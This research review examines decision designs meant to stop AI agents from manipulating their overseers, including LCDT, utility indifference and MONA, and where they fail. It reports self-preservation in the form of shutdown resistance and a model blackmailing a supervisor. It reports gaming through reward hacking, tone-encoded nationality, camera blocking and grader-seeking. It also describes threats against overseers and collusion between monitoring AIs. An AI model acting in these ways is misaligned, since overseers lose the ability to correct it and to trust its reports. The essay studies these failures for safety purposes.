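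In the original report example, an LCDT agent with an even prior expects 7 from an honest report, but would expect 10 if it could disconnect the stop button. It would therefore give up anything less than 3 to disconnect it, even though it has no incentive to influence the overseer's instruction.

Shimi had not thought of this case, but considered it closer to open misbehaviour than to deception. The agent assumes that nothing it does will change how observers react, so it has no reason to hide the new wiring. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide it, but noted that it had no reason to reveal it either. Collman also warned that training the agent to stop making the swaps people notice would leave the ones they don't notice.

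Collman's other objection is that an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm that happens through people's decisions for a tiny gain elsewhere, even if its goal counts that harm. Suppose an agent's utility falls by 1,000 if people stay in a burning building and by 0.01 if it warns them. A warning raises the probability that they leave from 0.1 to 0.9. A CDT agent warns them, because this reduces its expected loss by 800. An LCDT agent assumes that they are equally likely to leave either way, so it doesn't warn them and avoids losing the 0.01. Collman's own example was an agent that deletes itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will produce the same output anyway.

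Hubinger replied that an agent that was going to delete itself would do so in training, where people could see and correct the problem. Collman accepted that LCDT prevents deception, but did not see how training could find an LCDT agent that consistently did the right thing. Because the decision rule itself causes the fault, Collman expected unacceptable behaviour under almost any goal, wherever the agent's actions could have bad side effects on people.

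Hubinger answered that an agent whose only goal was to imitate HCH would avoid the problem, because it couldn't raise its score by harming people. This answer doesn't cover agents with other goals.

Overseers also have to notice faults in training before they can correct them. In the changed report example, an LCDT agent misleads its overseers in training just as it would in deployment, so they can correct it only if they check the work independently and discover that the report was misleading.

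### Incentivised side effects

The agents in the changed report example mislead the overseer as a side effect of saving effort. Such side effects can be systematic when the actions that earn the most reward also tend to influence people, as with the recommender whose most popular videos are also persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues call these incentivised side effects.

In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman show how this can defeat a design that ignores changes in people's opinions. In their example, based on a patented method for selling items in mobile games, an agent matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides that the opponent won because of the weapon, and buys one. To remove the agent's incentive to change the player's opinion, designers could score it on what the player would have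 bought if they had still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

The design removes the motive to manipulate when the agent chooses whether a player faces an opponent with a plain longsword or one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword changes how they rank the two. Under their original ranking, the player would buy the longsword after either match, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword. It might still choose that opponent, because it has no reason to avoid changing the player's ranking.

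The design can fail if the flashy weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace also starts learning how to use one. To score that match, the agent has to predict what the player would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original ranking. In the agent's data, players' knowledge of maces and their ranking always change together. The agent may learn that purchases depend on the ranking, in which case the design works. But the data fit equally well if purchases depend on what the player has learned. If the agent learns that instead, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps promoting the mace.

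Armstrong and Gorman trace the failure to mutual information, meaning that knowing one variable tells you something about another. Here, what players have learned reveals how they rank the weapons, so the model can use one in place of the other. More varied data may help, but players who learn about maces without changing their ranking are likely to be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace because it looks good, and the agent would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did.

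One of the researchers who had defined control incentives agreed in the comments that an agent can influence something without having an incentive to control it. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to clarify the distinction. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The player would still end up with the mace, even though a causal diagram would correctly show no incentive to change the player's ranking.

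Holtman suggested in another comment that designers could also hold the player's knowledge at its original value. They could do the same for any other variables that carried the same information, but each one would make the agent worse at increasing sales. Eventually, Holtman noted, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random. Armstrong and Gorman point out that Armstrong's original indifference method avoids this problem because it relies on a random future event independent of everything the agent does beforehand.

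### Whether unaimed influence is weaker

Defenders of these designs can accept all these examples and still argue that an agent usually influences people less when it isn't trying to. Holtman gives an example in which a website suggests five posts in turn, and a visitor leaves as soon as they decline to click. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click on every later panda post. The expected numbers of clicks are:

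- five panda posts: 5 × 0.4 = 2
- five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

An ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that plans as if the visitor's opinions won't change expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats, which don't change those opinions. But if the visitor were 60 per cent likely to click on the first panda post, this agent would also show pandas and change the visitor's opinions as much as the ordinary agent does. Holtman adds that if every available post changes people's opinions, no method of choosing between posts will prevent that change.

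The report example also supports the defenders. A standard agent misleads the overseer unless doing so costs it at least 4, while the other designs mislead only if they gain by it. They also have no reason to make a misleading report persuasive. Suppose the agent can choose between three reports:

| Report | Effect on agent's effort | Probability of a stop | Standard agent | Utility indifference | Overseer |
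|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Careless | Saves 1 | 0.4 | 7 | 11 | 0.3 |
| Carefully deceptive | Costs 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 9 | −0.3 |

The standard agent chooses the carefully deceptive report, which leaves the overseer worse off than having no agent. The careless report, which the indifferent agent chooses, does much less damage. But in the changed report example, the easiest report was also the most misleading, so removing the incentive to manipulate did not protect the overseer.

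Removing the incentive could also make audits more effective. In the changed example, a standard agent gains 5 by misleading the overseer, so an audit that detects one misleading report in ten would need a penalty above 50 to deter it. For an agent using utility indifference, a penalty above 10 would be enough, provided the penalty applied whichever instruction the overseer gave. Both agents would still gain by evading the audit. Soares and colleagues warned of this problem with penalties for deception. An LCDT agent would ignore an audit by people, just as it ignores their grades.

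How much protection the designs provide in practice depends on how people respond to unintended influence, which is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation can't answer it, because its rules determine how easily preferences change.

Researchers could test this directly by giving real overseers reports from a standard agent, an agent built to one of these designs, and an agent that had to report accurately. They could then compare how many bad runs each group of overseers allowed to continue. They would need to vary how much effort a misleading report saved and how often the easiest report was also the most misleading. If the designs' defenders are right, overseers should do nearly as well with the redesigned agent as with the accurate one in most of these conditions. Researchers should also repeat the test with more capable agents, which might find more ways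 to save effort by misleading the overseer.

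## Whether a capable agent can plan with severed causal links

An LCDT agent can learn that its reports influence people, but it ignores this when it makes decisions. It therefore plans with a model that its own evidence contradicts. Critics doubt that such a model gives sensible predictions or that a capable agent would keep using it. Some agents might also influence people without relying on the causal links that LCDT cuts.

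### The burnt kite

In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman imagined an LCDT agent near a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, and the agent initially considers these equally likely.

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 10 per cent chance that it will burn the kite, which would leave the person able only to gesticulate. The agent then predicts:

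- flying the kite: 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6
- gesticulating: 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

An LCDT agent keeps these probabilities fixed whichever action it considers. If it considers burning the kite, it predicts that the kite will be gone and that the person will probably keep flying it.

Collman accepted that an agent could consistently assume that people ignore its actions when they choose between their options, since people would only have to think strangely for this to be true. But the agent can't consistently assume that people still have an option it has taken away. Nearly every action changes what somebody can do later, so Collman concluded that an LCDT agent must either believe that its actions do nothing or plan with a contradictory model.

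Hubinger accepted the contradiction because it appears only when the agent makes a decision. Shimi denied that there was a contradiction, because the edited model leaves out the information that would reveal one.

Holtman pointed out that a causal model always computes a score for an action, however odd the situation. In this case, the agent would predict that the person mimes flying a kite. Holtman thought the scores might also be odd, and possibly dangerous if the model had to predict situations very unlike those it had learned from. But a model with the right errors could remove a harmful incentive and still be good enough for the agent's job.

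Collman's reply was that the prediction would depend on how someone had drawn the diagram. Suppose the agent gains 5 if the person takes photographs from the kite, which happens whenever they fly it, and 1 from the warmth of burning it. A designer could draw the photographs as depending only on the person's decision to fly the kite, or on both the decision and the kite. The two diagrams agree until LCDT cuts the link to the person's decision:

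| Model | Leave the kite | Burn the kite |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT, photographs depend on the decision | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.6 × 5 + 1 = 4 |
| LCDT, photographs depend on the decision and the kite | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 1 |
| Accurate model | 2/3 × 5 ≈ 3.3 | 1 |

With the first diagram, the agent burns the kite and still expects photographs. Collman noticed the same problem in his example of an agent that deletes itself to free up space. Deletion looks worthwhile if the diagram has an arrow straight from deletion to free space, but pointless if the path runs through the size of the agent's future self, which LCDT holds fixed. Designers could check a small diagram for such cases, but would find this much harder in a large model that the agent had learned.

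Collman suggested removing the contradiction by adding a node, immediately after the agent's decision, that represents what other people will be able to do. The decision's other effects would pass through this node, and LCDT would hold it fixed as if it were part of an agent. The agent would then predict that any attempt to burn the kite would fail, because the person would still be able to fly it. The drawback is that the agent would expect nearly all of its actions to fail. Collman was unsure whether the idea would work, and noted that it would not prevent harmful side effects.

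### Finding the agents in a model

LCDT cuts a link only if the model marks the node at its end as an agent's decision. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT does nothing to prevent deception if the model represents a person as a mechanism with no part that counts as an agent. In the report example, the model might represent the overseer as light entering the eyes, signals passing through the brain and a finger moving towards a button. The agent would then cut no links and, like a CDT agent, would expect 8 from a misleading report and 5 from an honest one.

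One commenter imagined an agent that is sure it can't influence people but has found inputs to "biological neural nets" that achieve its goals. Shimi replied that the model should recognise when it has split an agent into parts, and still treat the whole as beyond its influence. Nobody in the discussion knew how to ensure this.

Shimi and Hubinger hope that a learned model will contain the concept of an agent anyway. Large language models, for example, may need it to reproduce text about people's plans and wishes. Designers could also train the system to copy how people attribute beliefs and goals to things. People tend to see agents where there are none, so this method would probably mark too many nodes rather than too few. Marking too many is safer but makes the agent less useful. If the model marked a thermostat as an agent, an LCDT agent would see no point in adjusting it.

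Holtman noted that a single node in a learned model may represent a large part of the agent's surroundings, including people and conveyor belts. Designers would have to separate the people from the rest, though Holtman thought even an imperfect separation would suppress some kinds of manipulation. Shimi expected a competitive agent would have to model people in more detail than a single node allows, but a more detailed model has more parts that don't look like agents.

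The opposite problem arises when the LCDT agent's own simulation of a person counts as an agent, because it then misjudges changes to the simulation. Collman added that this could happen by accident, even if the LCDT agent looked for ways to simulate people without creating agents.

Collman considered letting LCDT agents influence certain other LCDT agents, arranged in numbered levels, so that they could safely create one another. He doubted this would help, because an agent that is indifferent to its influence on something can't reliably avoid creating it.

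### Whether the agent would keep the rule

Hubinger argued that an LCDT agent would know about the missing links and not care about them. Anyone who expects it to abandon LCDT has to show that LCDT would recommend doing so. But an LCDT agent expects to gain nothing by rewriting its decision rule, as in Shimi and Hubinger's test problems.

The agent also expects to lose nothing by changing its decision rule. Suppose that replacing LCDT with ordinary CDT would save computing time worth 0.01 to the agent. The agent assumes that its later decisions will be the same either way, so it makes the replacement. Hubinger's argument that the agent will keep LCDT therefore holds only if switching brings no other benefit, however small.

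The problem of identifying agents also affects self-modification. The commenter who had imagined the neural inputs thought an agent might believe it couldn't influence its future self, yet still change a few logic gates in its own processor. The commenter thought LCDT could give other safety research more time but would stop working once agents became intelligent enough.

Part of the reason was that an agent might recover the missing knowledge as a correlation. It could notice that when agents like itself took some action, people responded usefully 90 per cent of the time, and value the action accordingly. Shimi replied that this would happen only if designers had implemented LCDT imperfectly. A true LCDT agent can learn the correlation but doesn't use it to make decisions.

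Another commenter doubted that the knowledge would stay separate, arguing that an agent able to build a causal model would use the same reasoning to work out that some links were missing. The commenter compared LCDT to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer but smoking is harmless. A CDT agent knows that smokers get cancer more often, but doesn't count this against smoking. Likewise, an LCDT agent knows that people whose kites have burned don't fly them, but doesn't count this as an effect of burning a kite. The comparison holds only if the agent ignores correlations that don't come from its action's effects, which not every decision theory does.

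### Influence without a causal arrow

MacDermott and colleagues compare decision theories using mechanised causal graphs. These give each variable an extra node, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on this rule:

- decision rule → decision → payoff
- decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → payoff

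Let D be the decision, D̃ the decision rule and O what the agent has observed. The theories differ in which node they use and whether they intervene on it:

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (CDT) | E[U \| do(D = d), O = o] | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Evidential (EDT) | E[U \| D = d, O = o] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
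| Functional (FDT) | E[U \| do(D̃ = d̃)] | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the version with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there. The predictor has put the million there if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the money. In the twin problem, two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if both defect.

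A CDT agent's intervention cuts its decision off from its decision rule, so the decision gives it no evidence about the prediction or the twin. An EDT agent keeps that connection and treats its decision as evidence of both. An FDT agent chooses the rule itself, as if setting the behaviour of all its copies at once. It ignores what it has observed, so it takes only one of the transparent boxes even when it can see the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a policy of taking one box when the million is there earns $990,010 on average, while always taking both earns $11,000.

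MacDermott and colleagues point out that FDT needs a different kind of causal model, in which a program's logical output can have effects. They say nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could discover those effects by observation or experiment.

The report example shows why cutting a causal link may not restrain an EDT or FDT agent. Suppose the overseer has dealt with earlier runs of the same agent, which the agent can't remember. If those runs filed misleading reports, the overseer came to trust the agent and now stops it one time in ten. If they filed honest ones, the overseer stops it half the time. Designers delete the arrow from the new report to the overseer's instruction, and the agent initially thinks the two histories equally likely. If it follows the same rule in every run, the expected utilities are:

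| Theory | Honest report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |
| EDT or FDT | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

No causal arrow leads from the new report to the overseer's instruction, so the CDT agent tells the truth. The EDT and FDT agents still mislead the overseer. The EDT agent treats filing a misleading report as evidence that earlier runs did the same, and therefore that the overseer trusts it. The FDT agent chooses one rule for all the runs together.

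An FDT agent might also use threats. FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer even when paying $1 once would avoid ruin, because potential blackmailers have less reason to target someone who never pays. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique, calls this recommendation "insane". An AI agent could apply similar reasoning to its overseer. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to the agent, and it adopts a rule of destroying the work whenever it is stopped, even though this lowers its payoff by 1. If the overseer foresees this and stops it one time in ten instead of half the time, the agent expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 instead of 5. The destruction would come after the instruction to stop, so there is no causal link from the destruction to the instruction that designers could cut.

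MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier work on agents' incentives analysed only agents that use CDT, and that agents using other theories will face different incentives. An EDT or FDT agent may therefore have a motive to manipulate the overseer even if the causal diagram has no path through the overseer.

### A thousand simulated copies

Even an agent that reasons causally may respond to influence from outside its apparent situation. A commenter on LCDT imagined an outsider who simulates 1,000 copies of the agent and rewards them for taking some action. An agent that can't tell whether it is the original may take the action in case it is a copy. LCDT doesn't prevent this, because the reward can come from a simple program that doesn't count as an agent.

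Suppose the original agent values an honest report 1 more than a misleading one, and the outsider rewards each copy for filing a misleading report. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of the 1,000 copies sees a 1 in 1,001 chance that it is the original, so a reward of just over 0.001 per copy is enough to make it mislead the overseer. The outsider could also reward copies for behaving well in training, which might lead an LCDT agent to hide a bad goal that it would otherwise reveal. The commenter suggested giving the agent better prior beliefs or a different decision theory. An agent certain that it was the original would ignore the offer.

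A similar uncertainty can affect agents that don't plan ahead. *Open Problems in Myopia* considers a button that takes 10 points from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that cares only about its present reward may still avoid pressing the button if it doesn't know which step it has reached.

Beliefs about simulation can also make a CDT agent behave more like an EDT or FDT agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies CDT agents that think they may be inside a predictor's simulation. Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem, assigns a 50% probability to being simulated, and cares about the real agent's winnings. Taking one box then has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000, because the simulated choice leads the predictor to fill the box, and an expected loss of only 0.5 × $1,000. The paper also shows that in another problem, a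 simple version of these beliefs leads the agent away from the policy it would have chosen in advance.

### What reinforcement learning can converge to

Designers may not be able to choose an agent's decision theory directly, since training may determine how it behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn a value for each action and come to choose the one with the highest value. In their environments, rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. For example, a self-driving car that drives carefully may have fewer accidents, but if other drivers learn that cars of its type are always careful, they may cut in front of it more often.

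In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10p
- two boxes: 5 + 10p
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

For any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so an agent that compares the two actions learns to take both and earns 5. The best policy is to always take one box (p = 1), which earns 10.

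Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent's value estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the final policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one available given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only policy that meets this condition is always taking both boxes. Their proof covers common methods such as Q-learning, as long as the agent keeps trying every action and rewards change smoothly with its policy.

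This result suggests that value-based training would discourage threats like the FDT agent's. Once the overseer has stopped the agent, destroying its own work lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and gains it nothing, so no strongly ratifiable policy includes it. But if the agent stops trying alternatives, the final policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the actions it actually takes in a given situation are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation is weakly ratifiable, so an agent that never tried anything else could keep making the threat.

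Training may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a person chooses between two cities, and Death goes to whichever one he predicts they will choose. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action it currently values most can't learn this policy, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues prove that in some other problems, agents that choose more randomly and only gradually shift toward the best action also fail to converge. They didn't study policy-gradient methods.

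An agent that evaluates whole policies can avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built one that chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held either $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the opaque box instead of both raises the chance of getting the $10 by 2α − 1 but gives up $1. Taking one box is therefore better when 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55, and the agent switched from two boxes to one at this point. The agent had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to make this switch from experience.

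*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself where a CDT agent would defect. Meulemans and colleagues consider this a useful theoretical model of current AI agents, because the models underlying those agents also predict both actions and observations.

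If trained models reason this way, safety schemes that use one AI to check another may be less reliable. MacDermott and colleagues warn that these schemes often depend on each AI doing best by exposing the other, and that AIs using some decision theories could both do better by colluding against their overseers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that language models can become more cooperative when they receive signals that they are similar. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb's problem and related puzzles. Cutting the causal links between two such models might not stop them from colluding, because each could use its own choice to predict the other's.

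## Whether trained models can be made to decide this way

A programmer can write LCDT or a path-specific objective into a small planning program, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, not from a decision rule that someone wrote. Developers find out what the model has learned by testing it. To apply one of these designs, they would have to train a model until it behaved as the design requires, and then find out whether it would do the same in situations they hadn't tested.

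### How current models respond to shutdown

Thorstad reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen leading models used a command to fetch and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

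An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when also told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, but only 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more in that case. More likely, the models had treated finishing the problems as their instructions and the shutdown as an obstacle. Thorstad adds that the test was a single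 task in which nothing harmful was at stake.

That test included no person to influence, but Thorstad also describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) that had a fictional supervisor. Claude 4 had access to emails showing that the supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested obedience on a much larger scale in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. They took 50 recordings each from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real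 developers' sessions with coding agents. With six wordings of the request, ten cut-off points and seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the model had no way to check who was asking. In a third set, they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the model read while working, where stopping is the mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

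| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

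Much of the disobedience therefore seems to come from doubt about who is asking. A signature can settle that doubt, but a decision rule that makes an agent indifferent to being stopped would not. Doubt doesn't explain everything, though, because 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. In one case, Kimi received an order to stop, with a warning that it had nearly used up its token budget, and hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a second AI model sorted them.

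These tests measure what Carey and Everitt call obedience, but not what they call vigilance. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They suggest future tests in which the agent can affect whether anyone requests one.

### Optimising one step at a time

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval may be the closest researchers have come to using these designs to train language models on longer tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *MONA* to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were concerned with multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later reward and an overseer may not recognise the plan.

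Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the action at step i by the reward it earns at once plus the discounted rewards that follow:

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later terms and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

r(i) + A(i),

where A(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained this way can still learn to work towards distant results, but only by steps that look useful to the overseer.

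In the report example, suppose the report is one step and the work that earns 10 points is the next. An ordinary agent counts the 10 points, so it misleads the overseer to protect them. A MONA agent counts only the points it loses by writing the report and the approval the report receives. If the overseer approves equally of both reports, the honest one scores 1 point more. If the misleading report looks better and earns more than 1 extra point of approval, the agent still misleads the overseer.

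According to Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent at step i has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but on no later state or reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA, like LCDT, therefore removes the agent's incentive to influence its own later decisions, but it leaves the incentive to influence the person judging the current step. Removing that incentive too would make human approval useless for training, as it is for an LCDT agent.

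#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of them with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

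In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described a teacher's finances favourably if she was Welsh and doubtfully if she was English, even though her income and expenses were the same. The MONA model scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference to its score.

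The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. An ordinary neural-network agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while a MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

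The approval in that experiment came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could perform. Heath replaced the calculation with two learned classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and thinks it was undertrained. Because the agent rarely finished the task, it had little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

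Approval has to depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what the action turns out to achieve. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task, and used its result as the approval for the summary. As in decoupled approval, the learning agent did not bring about the consequences itself. The hidden signals still came back, because a summary that hinted at nationality led the frozen copy to the right decision and so earned more approval.

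That requirement limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that experts first took for a blunder, made by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. MONA probably would not have taught AlphaGo that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user.

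The training objective also doesn't fully determine what the model learns. MONA removes the reward for setting up later gains, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee a model without long-term aims. A model might have acquired such aims elsewhere and could pursue them even though MONA never rewarded it for doing so.

### An adviser that builds reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a mathematical model that shows why the horizon matters when an agent can only talk. In the model, an adviser earns approval from a person in each round of a conversation. The person's reliance, ε, is the share of their actions that follow the advice. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, or it can flatter the person, which is slightly less useful but builds reliance.

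In one of Oberman's numerical examples, flattery costs the adviser 0.1 of approval at once and closes a tenth of the gap between ε and 1. Approval in every later round rises by the same amount as ε, because people who rely on an adviser question it less. Starting from no reliance, one flattering message therefore costs 0.1 now and earns 0.1 in each later round, which is worth

0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ).

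This exceeds the cost only if γ is above 0.5. Each further message adds less, because less of the gap remains. The adviser stops flattering once reliance reaches 1 − (1 − γ)/γ, and if reliance doesn't fade it then stays where it is:

| Discount factor | Reliance at which flattery stops paying | Flattering messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never pays | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 21 |

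An overseer who followed such an adviser eight times out of nine would seldom stop it when it advised them not to, even though no single message had deceived them. Oberman proves that checking messages one at a time can't prevent this. The check allows each message as much influence as the overseer's current reliance gives it, so every message passes while reliance grows.

MONA corresponds to a discount factor of 0, at which the adviser never flatters, provided that flattery immediately lowers approval. If people rated flattery above a plain answer, even an adviser that gives the future no weight would flatter them, which is the single-step hack that MONA can't prevent.

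Deployers can also shorten the relationship instead of changing the adviser. Suppose flattery closes only a hundredth of the gap and γ is 0.95. If the adviser's influence is reset after 15 rounds, a flattering first message gains back 0.097, less than the 0.1 it loses. With 16 rounds it gains back 0.102, so the adviser flatters. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose, but the adviser still gains by building reliance up to the cap. These results assume an adviser that maximises approval perfectly. Oberman has no data on how quickly real people come to rely on advice, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to real products.

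### Models that work for the grader

Training methods such as MONA and DReST change what earns reward, but whether they also install a decision rule depends on what the model learns from that reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model chooses its actions by reasoning about what will earn a high reward. A reward-seeking model might decide against cheating on a programming test only because a grader would probably notice. It behaves as intended, but would cheat if it expected to get away with it.

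In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards something and that another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please different authorities, and it correctly identified which authority each model served.

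They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to complete its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
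| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader over users, the company's leadership and the law, while their preferences among those other authorities changed little. The increase was larger on some tasks than on others.

Grading a model on whether it follows a rule against influencing the grader may therefore not teach it the rule. A model that had learned the rule and a model that had learned to satisfy graders would earn the same reward, but the second would abandon the rule wherever it believed that graders wanted something else or weren't looking. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training tasks, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, may fail here because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly does well on the new tasks too. Training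 against bad behaviour might only teach it what graders reward in those particular cases.

Reward-seeking may not be inevitable, however. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The models or their training might explain the difference, but two models are too few to tell.

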